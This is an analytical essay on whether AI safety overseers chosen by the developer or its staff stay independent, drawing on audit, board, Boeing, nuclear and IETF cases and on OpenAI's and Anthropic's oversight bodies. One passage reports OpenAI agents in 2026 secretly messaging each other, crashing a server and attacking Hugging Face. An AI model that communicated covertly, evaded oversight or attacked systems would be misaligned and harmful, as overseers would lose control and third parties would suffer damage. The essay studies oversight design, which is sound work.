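An earlier Volkswagen scandal involved the representatives themselves. Klaus Volkert led the company's works council from 1990 to 2005 and also sat on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the executives. Over about ten years, Peter Hartz, the personnel executive, approved nearly €2 million in special bonuses for Volkert. Volkswagen also paid for pleasure trips and prostitutes for works council members.

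The payments became public in 2005. Hartz confessed in court in January 2007 and received a two-year suspended prison sentence and a fine. A year later the court sentenced Volkert to two years and nine months in prison. The case centred on the misuse of company money, so the judges did not have to decide whether the bonuses had changed any vote.

Workers had elected Volkert in the normal way, and Volkswagen's management could not easily fire him. Management got around both safeguards by paying him generously, and the workers, who did not know about the money, kept re-electing him.

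German law forbids employers to favour works council members, so Hartz needed secrecy. An AI developer might not, because its managers may decide each year which engineers get extra shares. A safety board member who received an unusually large grant after a year of raising few objections would have broken no law. Voters could guard against this only if they knew what their representatives were paid.

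### How to find out

Secret ballots on real releases would be much better evidence than petitions and donations. Before a launch, an outside body could record what management wanted and then have the technical staff vote anonymously on whether to release or delay the model. The vote need not be binding, so a developer could try this without setting up a safety board or adopting anything as ambitious as Ferreras's two-chamber firm.

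If the staff nearly always voted as management wished in easy cases, that would prove little, because both might correctly think that the model was safe. Cases in which outside evaluators had recommended a delay would be more informative. If the staff sided with management in nearly all of those too, it would be hard to call them a separate selector.

The ballot could also help distinguish between motives that the 2023 letter did not separate. The organisers could ask a random half of the staff to vote under their own names and let the rest vote in secret. If a much larger share of the secret voters favoured delay, fear or social pressure would be the likely reason. With 500 voters in each half, a gap of less than about six percentage points could easily be chance. Comparing employees who own many shares with those who own few would give a rough idea of how much money matters, though the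 first group would also have worked there longer and hold more senior jobs.

Developers have a reason to refuse, because if a model later hurt people, the victims' lawyers would seek to use any record showing that most of the company's own engineers had voted to delay it.

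## How much selection by the supervised party changes what overseers do

Even if an AI developer's technical staff mostly want what management wants, the people they elect could still turn out to be strict once in office, as Nixon's appointees to the Supreme Court did. Researchers have measured how overseers behave when the people they oversee have chosen them, in settings such as polluting factories, Italian town halls and large American companies. None of this research covers a board that employees elect, so each result needs some adjustment before it can be applied to the safety board.

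### The Gujarat audit experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered the more polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was to visit in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the state regulator.

As safeguards, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. These rules did little good. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (just under $500) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported.

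*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a different arrangement, which the researchers ran with the regulator. The sample was all 473 plants that needed this kind of audit in two industrial regions. A lottery assigned 233 of them to new rules for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditors a flat rate of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

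Near the end of the second year, the engineers made the same surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old rules. The share of readings within the legal limits was 29 percentage points higher in the auditors' reports than in the engineers' measurements. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, the auditors reported 93 percent of readings within the limit, while the engineers found 41 percent. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, where they would show compliance without attracting attention.

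| Dust readings between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit | Auditors' reports | Engineers' re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that chose their auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new rules | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, the new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, from 29 percentage points to around five. Plants seem to have responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator usually threatened to close a plant or cut off its power when readings exceeded ten times the limit, but seldom did so for small violations.

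The pollution result is less certain than the result on honest reporting. A few plants with extreme readings account for much of it, and capping the highest one percent of readings reduces the fall in pollution to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

We also can't tell from the experiment how much of the improvement came from taking away the plants' choice of auditor, because plants simultaneously lost control over the auditor's fee and could no longer assume that nobody would check the numbers. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, and they argue that some of the changes would fail alone. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would want a reputation for leniency even if a central fund paid them. And random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of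 taking measurements. There is some evidence that pay mattered separately, because the pollution levels that auditors reported jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just as the accuracy bonus began. The 80 percent figure therefore probably overstates what changing who picks the auditor would achieve by itself.

The experiment also gives evidence about which of the four channels of influence was at work. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. If plants had simply picked auditors who were sincerely lenient about pollution, those auditors should have been lenient everywhere. The hope of being rehired, or the fear of being dropped, fits the pattern much better.

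A plant's owner always gains from a clean report, while the engineers who elect a safety board might reelect a member for being tough. But a lenient board member would be harder to catch than a lenient auditor. A second team can check an auditor's readings by measuring the same wastewater ten days later, whereas two competent engineers can honestly disagree about whether a model is safe enough to release.

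### Italian auditors drawn by lot

Italy later made a change that comes closer to isolating the effect of selection. Professional auditors check every Italian municipality's budget and advise the town on its finances. Until 2012 the town council, in which the mayor always has a majority, chose them for a three-year term and could reappoint them. In 2011, during the European debt crisis, the national government decided that a computer would draw their names from a list of qualified accountants. The auditors' duties and the rules on their pay stayed the same.

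Each town switched when its auditor's term ended, between December 2012 and 2015. The timing was unrelated to the town's finances, so researchers could compare towns that switched early with those that switched late.

*From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli 2022) shows how thoroughly the lottery broke the ties between mayors and auditors. The share of auditors who lived in the town they audited fell from 31 percent before the reform to less than one percent after it. The share serving a second term in the same town fell from 57 percent to one percent, and the share with the same surname as a local politician fell from seven percent to one percent.

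Towns then ran budget surpluses about eight percent larger and spent nine percent more on repaying debt. They raised the money mainly by collecting over 20 percent more property tax. Tax rates did not rise, and the effect was stronger in towns with more undeclared buildings, so mayors had probably been tolerating tax evasion that the new auditors made harder to ignore.

Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020), in *Auditors’ Conflict of Interest*, had already studied the same reform and found that reported surpluses fell by 34 to 42 euros per resident, or by 9 to 15 euros when extreme values are left out. They suspect that the old auditors had been hiding bad finances and the new ones did not. To check, they used Benford's law, a pattern in which genuine figures start with 1 far more often than with 9. After the reform, towns' accounts fitted the law better in central and southern Italy, but not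 in the country as a whole.

Vannutelli's definition of a surplus excludes transfers from other levels of government and interest on old debts, and the sample excludes the self-governing regions that Barone and colleagues use for comparison. These differences may explain why the two studies' results conflict. But Vannutelli treats a rise in surpluses as evidence that auditors became more independent, while Barone and colleagues treat a fall as evidence of the same thing. Barone and colleagues' own table for towns with more than 15,000 people also shows reported surpluses rising, by 23 to 36 euros per resident. The lottery clearly cut the auditors' ties to mayors, but its effect on budgets is much less certain.

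The reform abolished reappointment as well as the mayor's choice of auditor, so its effect mixes a change in auditors' incentives with a change in who becomes an auditor. Vannutelli finds larger effects in towns whose last chosen auditor was in a first term and could still hope for a second, which suggests that the prospect of reappointment mattered. In small towns, most of the improvement came from auditors who had never worked for a municipality before, so screening seems to have mattered too.

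In a more recent summary, Vannutelli reports that the improvement was larger where the new auditors had more expertise. This gives some support to a staff vote, because a selector with no stake in the result may still choose badly if it can't recognise a good auditor. Italy dealt with this by setting minimum experience requirements for the lottery, and an AI developer could do the same.

Judges who serve until a fixed retirement age don't need reappointment, so they show the effect of screening more clearly. In 2010 Pakistan moved the choice of high court judges from the president to a commission made up mainly of judges. Mehmood (2022), in *The Impact of Presidential Appointment of Judges*, used judges' ages to compare courts, since compulsory retirement determined how quickly each court received judges chosen by the commission. According to a New Economic School summary, a 10 percent rise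 in these judges reduced the government's victories by about two percentage points. Hashimoto, Park and Wu, in *Computational Reproducibility of "The Impact of Presidential Appointment of Judges"*, re-ran the analysis and got the same main results.

The president could not dismiss the older judges at will or decline to renew them, so the difference probably comes mostly from who was chosen, which secure tenure does not change.

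### Directors who arrive after the chief executive

Shareholders in American companies almost always approve the proposed list of candidates for director, and the chief executive usually has some influence over the list. In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) tested whether this influence makes directors less willing to control the chief executive. They define *co-option* as the share of directors who joined the board after the chief executive took office. The word can also mean that a board chooses its own new members, but here it refers to the influence of the executive whom the board monitors.

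If four of a board's ten directors have joined since the chief executive took office five years ago, co-option is 0.4. If new directors then replace two of the other six, it rises to 0.6, even if all the newcomers are independent in the usual sense of having no job or business ties with the company. A second version counts years of service, because directors may gain influence as they stay. If, before those replacements, the four newcomers had served three years each and the other six directors eight years each, the newcomers would account for 12 of the board's 60 years of service, which gives 0.2.

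Coles and colleagues applied the measure to data from 1996 to 2010 on about 1,500 listed American companies. On average, 69 percent of directors counted as independent, but 47 percent had joined the board after the chief executive took office.

Boards are normally more likely to dismiss a chief executive after the company's shares do badly. This link was almost two thirds weaker when co-option was one standard deviation above average, equivalent to about three more directors on a ten-person board having arrived after the chief executive. The chief executive's pay also rose with co-option, but it was not tied more closely to results. The usual measure of board independence explained little about pay or dismissals. Among directors who arrived after the chief executive, the independent ones seemed to monitor no better than the others.

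The finding on dismissals relies on a rough measure. Companies often describe a firing as a resignation, so the study counts every chief executive's departure before the age of 60 as forced, though some must have been voluntary. By that count, companies with more co-opted boards lost their chief executives more often overall, other things being equal, but the departures were less closely linked to poor results.

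Causation is also hard to establish. A successful chief executive stays longer and so sees more directors join the board. If the board then forgives a bad year and pays generously, it may be rewarding a good record. Coles and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing each company with itself over time and by removing the part of co-option that the chief executive's tenure could explain, and their result on dismissals remained.

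They also used a 2002 change in stock exchange rules that required listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short had to appoint new ones, so their co-option rose for reasons unrelated to the chief executive's performance. The results were broadly similar. But the new rules also reduced chief executives' influence over nominations, so chief executives may not have chosen these directors. If these directors still monitored weakly, this may be partly because newcomers know less about the company or defer to those already there.

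Later research is more mixed. Ghafoor, Yousaf and Li (2024), in *Co-opted Boards and Corporate Cash Holdings*, found that companies with more co-opted boards keep more cash, and interpret this as managers serving their own interests. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* links such boards to more innovation, because managers worry less about losing their jobs if a risky project fails. The same job security could explain both findings. At an AI developer, a chief executive with loyal directors could rush out a risky model, or delay one and accept a bad quarter, with less fear of being fired.

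The chief executive can influence both who joins the board and who stays, so these studies cannot separate the effect of screening from that of directors' hope of being reappointed. A shared outlook between directors and the chief executive would produce the same pattern.

They also transfer poorly to a board that staff elect. Taken literally, the measure would count everyone who joined the safety board after the chief executive took office as co-opted, even someone the engineers had elected against management's wishes. A more useful measure would be the share of the technical staff hired under the current chief executive. At a developer whose founder still runs it, that share is 100%. But dozens of managers make those hires, mostly looking for technical skill, so the voters are much less carefully chosen than a ten-person board. There is no good reason to expect an effect as large as the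 one Coles and colleagues found.

### Boeing's in-house certifiers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify that new aircraft are safe, but it doesn't have enough staff to check every part itself. Its Organization Designation Authorization programme lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work and approve designs on the agency's behalf. Boeing calls these employees unit members. Before Congress changed the system in 2020, the company selected them itself. It also paid their salaries, and their careers depended on it.

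In November 2016, a few months before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, an internal Boeing survey asked employees about this arrangement. Of those who responded, 39 percent perceived undue pressure and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it, according to DeFazio and Larsen, who led the later House investigation. Those percentages are high for people whose job includes saying no. But there is no comparable survey from a manufacturer that didn't pick its own certifiers, so we can't tell how much of the pressure came from selection. A government inspector working to Boeing's deadlines might have felt some of it too.

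Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people (Claims Journal, 2020). In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS came on in normal flying conditions and wrongly pushed the nose down. Boeing officials had told the FAA at least twice that pilots' manuals and training did not need to cover MCAS, because it would operate only far outside normal flying conditions.

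The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames the 737 MAX crashes on faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, its managers' lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The investigators, who worked for the committee's Democratic majority, described several cases in which Boeing's certifiers had failed to protect the FAA's interests. They also found that the FAA had ruled in Boeing's favour against its own inspectors' recommendations, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. Boeing had not chosen those inspectors or their superiors, so having outsiders appoint the overseers did not guarantee firm decisions either.

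The pressure may have continued after the crashes. Claims Journal also reported that the FAA sent Boeing letters in June 2019 and March 2020 about investigations into possible undue pressure on unit members.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Boeing still proposes and pays the unit members, but the FAA must approve each one and assign advisers to support them. Managers who interfere with the members' work can face civil penalties. Congress also ordered a panel of outside experts to examine the programme.

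In February 2024 the panel reported a "disconnect" on safety between Boeing's senior managers and its workers, and said that certifiers doubted they could raise problems without retaliation (Koenig (2024)). According to Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024), the panel's main finding on independence was that Boeing had reorganised the management of its certifiers, which left fewer opportunities for interference. But managers could still punish certifiers through their salaries and their *furlough ranking*, which affects who has to go when the company cuts staff. In September 2024 the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing (*Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024)).

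Boeing mainly illustrates the threat of removal, broadly defined to include losing a pay rise. Shared outlook may also have played a part, because certifiers who worked alongside the designers could have sincerely accepted the same faulty assumptions about MCAS. The available findings don't show how often certifiers kept quiet out of fear and how often out of agreement.

Boeing is the case most like a staff-chosen safety board, since its certifiers were also employees who had to judge their own company's product. The panel's finding about pay would apply almost unchanged, because engineers elected to the board would still be on the company's payroll. The lessons about selection apply less directly, because Boeing's managers picked the certifiers, whereas an AI developer's engineers would elect the board and might choose colleagues whom no manager would have picked. Board members would also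 vote together on a whole release and could back each other up, while a certifier may have to object alone to one part of a design.

### An experiment that changes only the selector

To isolate the effect of selection, a study would have to change who picks the overseers while keeping their pay, term, access to information and chance of being checked the same. An AI developer could run such a study using past releases, so no launch would have to wait for the results.

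Researchers would prepare 20 files on past models, each with the test results that a safety board would see. They would plant a serious flaw in ten of the files, such as a test for dangerous capabilities run with the wrong settings. They would recruit 240 qualified engineers from outside the company and divide them at random into three pools of 80. After all three pools had gone through the same interviews, the developer's managers would choose 40 reviewers from the first pool, the technical staff would elect 40 from the second, and a lottery would pick 40 from the third. All 120 reviewers would get the same files and the same fee, with no prospect of further work.

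Comparing how many flawed releases each group blocked would show how much the selector mattered. The researchers would also need to count the sound releases each group blocked, because a group that rejects everything is strict without being well informed. If engineers recognise good judgement in a candidate, as supporters of a staff vote believe, the group they chose should block more flawed releases and fewer sound ones than the lottery group.

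A study of this size would usually detect a difference of about 17 percentage points between two groups, after accounting for some reviewers being consistently stricter than others. It would therefore usually detect an effect as large as the 23-point drop in false reports in Gujarat, but it could miss a modest bias.

A second round, with new files, could separate the channels. The researchers would tell half of the reviewers chosen by the managers that the managers would also choose reviewers for a third, well-paid round, and tell the other half that a lottery would choose them. If the first half blocked fewer flawed releases than the second, the hope of reappointment would be the likely cause. Any remaining gap between the second half and the reviewers originally chosen by lottery, who would also face a lottery for the third round, would point to screening or a shared outlook. The same comparison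 would work for the reviewers elected by the staff.

Managers might choose reviewers more carefully for a real launch than for an exercise. The developer could make the exercise more realistic by promising in advance that some of the chosen reviewers would vote on an actual release.

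## Which safeguards have made internally selected overseers more independent

OpenAI and Anthropic already have several overseers chosen by the developer itself or by a body closely tied to it. Engineers elect none of them, but the rules governing these overseers give some idea of how much protection AI developers have been willing to grant them.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds and sells OpenAI's models. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the Foundation's board. Its present powers date from October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed the restructuring, describes the most important ones. When the company's directors decide safety and security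 questions, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The SSC can require extra safeguards or halt a release.

The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them, so the committee formally ranks above the executives it oversees. But the two boards have almost the same members. Until September 2026, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board, so every other committee member was overseeing a company they also helped direct.

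The Foundation also owns shares in the company worth close to $200 billion. If a delayed release cut the share price by 5 percent, the Foundation would lose about $10 billion that it could have given away. SSC members would not lose that money personally, but a charity's directors can care a great deal about its endowment.

Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its powers. Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that the SSC had formally requested a delay twice and had held up other models by asking for more data. He said nobody had pushed back. That is encouraging, but the lack of pushback could mean either that executives accept the committee's authority or that the delays had little effect on them. Nobody has said publicly which models were involved or how long the delays lasted.

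The best-known delay is harder to credit to the committee. Reuters reported in September 2026 (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. It's unclear whether the SSC ordered the decision, approved it or only heard about it. If management made the decision alone, it is evidence of management's caution but not of how independent the SSC is.

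The committee's greatest weakness may be a lack of information, since its members work part-time. Nathan Calvin of the AI policy nonprofit Encode told Fortune (2025) that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. Ten months after the restructuring, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone overseeing the company full time, although the Foundation had hired people to give grants.

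The escape of OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 shows why a safety committee shouldn't depend on the company for its information. A team at OpenAI noticed in May that agents working on separate tasks were leaving each other messages. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a particular evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations three days later. The attack on Hugging Face followed. It is not publicly known whether anyone told OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee about the earlier warnings. If no one did, the committee could not have acted on them.

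### Paul Christiano's appointment

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and advises the US government's AI testing centre. The Foundation says he will only be a non-voting observer on the company's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining both boards, but the Foundation's account is presumably more reliable. If it is correct, he would be the second Foundation director without a vote on the company's board, and the restructuring agreements required a second within a year.

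Someone screening for agreeable overseers would probably not have picked Christiano for OpenAI's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He also wrote that joining did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify.

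A board with close ties to the company can choose a critic, at least under pressure. The appointment came seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack and shortly before the deadline in the agreements. The critic is also one member among several, and the same board could choose differently once public attention has moved on.

His government job raises a separate conflict of interest, because the testing centre where he works evaluates OpenAI's models. The Foundation says he will recuse himself there from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This deals with the conflict, but it also removes one of the government's most experienced evaluators from work that few people can do.

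### The Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is much closer to management. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main policy on dangerous capabilities, describes the SAG as an internal group of the company's leaders that recommends safeguards. Leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and the SSC oversees those decisions. In 2024, as Caputo noted, the chief executive appointed the SAG's members.

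The group therefore has the expertise that supporters of a staff vote want, but almost none of the independence. A member who recommends an unwelcome delay is advising the same people who decide on promotions.

The company also controls most of the rules. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, the SAG, executives and several senior managers may propose changes, and the legal department oversees the process. Material changes go to the SSC "for oversight", but it is unclear whether the committee can refuse them. OpenAI publishes these changes and its reasons within 30 days of the update, so the public could learn of a weaker rule a month after it took effect.

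Not For Private Gain calls this framework a watered-down version of the older policy. For example, the older policy makes the SAG responsible for determining whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, and the new framework omits this. OpenAI says it will keep using both, and that the older policy covers practices beyond what the law requires. But the new framework, which contains fewer promises, is the one California can penalise the company for breaking.

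Korbak and colleagues also addressed their letter about their dismissals to a third body, the Mission Advisory Council, and wrote that it too was responsible for overseeing safety. It is unclear who chooses the council's members, who can remove them or whether they can block anything. Until OpenAI explains this, there is no good reason to count the council as an independent check.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

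Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's directors but does not review models itself. If the trustees thought a release was reckless, they would have to act through the directors they had chosen, or choose new ones. They therefore have a good deal of influence over the company's general direction but rather little over immediate decisions.

Anthropic chose the first trustees. It said in 2023 that trustees served one-year terms and that the sitting trustees would elect their successors. This co-option keeps management from choosing replacements, although an agreeable first group could keep choosing people like itself. Because terms are short, a trustee who wants to stay has to keep the other trustees happy. That is safer than having to please the chief executive, but it can still discourage dissent.

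In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. According to Fortune's report on the filing, trustees may not directly hold company stock. The seven co-founders own a company that holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything other than the trust's directors. The founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in that company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

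The amendment rule may be the most important part of the filing. In 2023 Anthropic said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. If the founders' share votes on such changes, no supermajority is possible without them, so they could block any attempt to weaken the trust. If they chose to support one, they would supply more than half the votes in favor. The trustees' security would therefore depend on the founders' continued support.

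| Body | Who appoints | Who can remove | What members may own | What it can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSC | The OpenAI Foundation's board | Presumably the same board | Unclear | Model releases |
| SAG | The chief executive, as of 2024 | Presumably the chief executive | Presumably company shares, like other employees | Nothing |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Sitting trustees, as of 2023 | Unclear | No direct holding of Anthropic stock | No releases, but it elects most directors |

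Other developers have not obviously done better. In December 2025 SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve developers' published safety frameworks against 65 criteria, some about governance and oversight. The totals ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A developer that had copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent, so most could have improved a lot by copying the others. The scores rate written commitments, though, so a company's actual practice could be better or worse than its score suggests.

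### Embedded assessors

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer under an agreement with it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having embedded assessors, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The developers choose these overseers, so any independence has to come from the terms of the agreement.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from the nonprofit METR had started to receive employee-like access. Anthropic also wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the six team members have company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can require some redactions of sensitive material. But Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs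 indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Clubic, 2026).

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. METR is examining misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. Apollo Research is looking for signs that models secretly work against their developers. Goodfire studies what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

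| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months |
| Access | Employee-like, including internal tools | Selected models, data and records |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI may request them for confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Publication | No veto by Anthropic | Two reports, with limits on using what employees say |

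Apollo faces unusual limits on using what OpenAI employees say. According to Apollo's explanation, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), if an engineer tells an assessor something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

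That last right is valuable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes it as part of "meta-transparency", the freedom to tell the public about the conditions of the work. A company can then still hide something, but not the fact that it has done so. Apollo has already used this freedom, which an assessor worried only about its next contract probably would not have done. In early December it said that OpenAI had narrowed the project, possibly so far that Apollo could not tell whether the models would act against users (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

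Critics think the access falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance, so an engineer with a complaint about a manager is unlikely to contact Apollo. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

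Korbak and colleagues warned in October that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify giving auditors much less access. The pilot is more limited than Altman promised in September, but there is no evidence that the dismissals were the reason. Security worries after the summer's attack could explain some of the restrictions just as well.

According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This delay is sensible for a security hole, because publishing it early would help attackers. It is harder to justify for a finding that managers ignored a warning, because then it mostly protects the managers.

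Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such close ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

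These objections are fair, and a ban on owning shares doesn't address them, since friends can have the same outlook without financial ties. But METR's work has had an effect. In November it published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and according to NPR the report alarmed people in the field and prompted calls for new regulation. It is not yet clear whether METR would keep its access if one of its reports led Anthropic to cancel a launch.

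Assessors at OpenAI can hope for reappointment, because their contracts last only four months or six weeks and the company will decide who comes back. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* do at least include cooling-off periods and disclosures of conflicts. Rewards other than reappointment can also be large. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

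Assessors also cannot block decisions. Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluation may achieve little if its findings have little influence on decisions. An assessor without a veto still helps a safety board that has one, because the board could read the assessor's reports before it votes.

### Safety committees at British nuclear sites

Britain has long required nuclear operators to appoint people to question the operators' plans. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) enforces a set of standard conditions at every licensed site. Condition 13 requires the operator to set up a nuclear safety committee and ask its advice on matters that the conditions or the regulator specify.

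By design, the operator chooses the members of the body that supervises it. The body must have at least seven members, including at least one who is independent of the operator's activities. A meeting needs five members, one of them independent. The operator must send the regulator each member's name, qualifications and experience, and any member the regulator objects to must leave.

Within 14 days of each meeting, the operator sends the regulator a full record of what the committee discussed and advised. If the operator intends to reject any advice, it must tell the regulator as soon as practicable and give reasons. The operator can't change the committee's terms of reference without the regulator's approval.

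Suppose the committee advises against restarting a reactor until engineers have replaced a valve, but the site director wants to restart anyway. The committee has no veto, so the director can reject its advice. Doing so is risky, however, because the regulator will receive the advice and the director's reasons, probably before the restart, and has legal powers to keep the plant shut.

This arrangement is useful even when the committee's independence is doubtful, because the regulator sees the arguments for itself and does not have to trust the committee completely. But a timid committee may never give advice that the operator wants to reject, and then the operator has nothing to report. One independent member out of seven may not change that. Nobody appears to have measured whether condition 13 makes committees bolder, so the case for it rests on its logic and its long use in a dangerous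 industry.

The practice of sending override notices to a regulator would transfer only partly from nuclear operators to AI developers. A nuclear operator takes its regulator seriously because the regulator can stop it from operating. No AI regulator in the United States has comparable powers. For now, the most plausible recipients of an override notice from OpenAI would be the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who already hold the company to its restructuring agreements.

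### Selection by lot at the Internet Engineering Task Force

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the technical standards that computers use to communicate online. Like an AI developer's technical staff, its participants are mostly engineers whose employers have a commercial interest in the outcome. It chooses its leaders through a nominating committee, under rules in a 2020 document, RFC 8713.

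The committee has ten voting members, drawn by lot from volunteers who have taken part in enough recent meetings. The organisers announce the method in advance and base the draw on unpredictable public numbers, such as lottery results, so anyone can repeat the calculation and check the result. Sitting leaders may not volunteer, and no more than two members can come from the same employer. The members interview candidates and pick the leaders, but they can't pick themselves, and another body must confirm their choices.

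The limit of two seats per employer matters because a random draw tends to reproduce any imbalance in the pool of volunteers. If one company supplied 60 of 100 volunteers, a simple draw would give it about six of the ten seats on average.

The IETF uses its lottery to select electors, who then use their judgement about who would lead well. This also avoids a common objection to choosing officials at random, which is that someone incompetent may be picked. The process is an indirect election in which nobody appoints the electors. In terms of the earlier example with 20 candidates, nobody can strike out names before the draw.

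Everyone inside a single company has the same employer, so a limit of two seats per employer would have to apply to divisions or senior managers instead. If the division that trains models supplied 70 percent of the volunteers, it would still get only two of the ten seats. Management could reorganise the divisions to get around this, so the rules would need to fix the boundaries before anyone volunteered.

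Choosing committee members by lot does not protect them after they serve. The ten members of an IETF committee serve for about a year and return to different employers, but ten engineers at an AI developer would return to the managers whose preferred candidates they might have rejected. Keeping their deliberations and individual votes secret would help, and the IETF requires confidentiality.

### A seven-seat safety board

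The following specimen board combines these safeguards. Its details are illustrative, and a developer could reasonably change many of them.

The technical staff elect all seven board members, three employees and four outsiders. A nominating committee drawn by lot from the staff, with at most two members from any division, finds the outside candidates and checks that all candidates are qualified. An outside firm runs a secret ballot. The board needs four votes to block a release.

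Four outsiders are needed because a smaller number would not solve the problem of employees sharing an outlook. Suppose a model is risky enough that every outsider would vote to block it, but each employee on the board has only a 20 percent chance of doing so. The outcome of the vote then depends on how similarly the employees think.

| Board | Chance of a block if employees decide separately | Chance of a block if employees always agree |
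|---|---|---|
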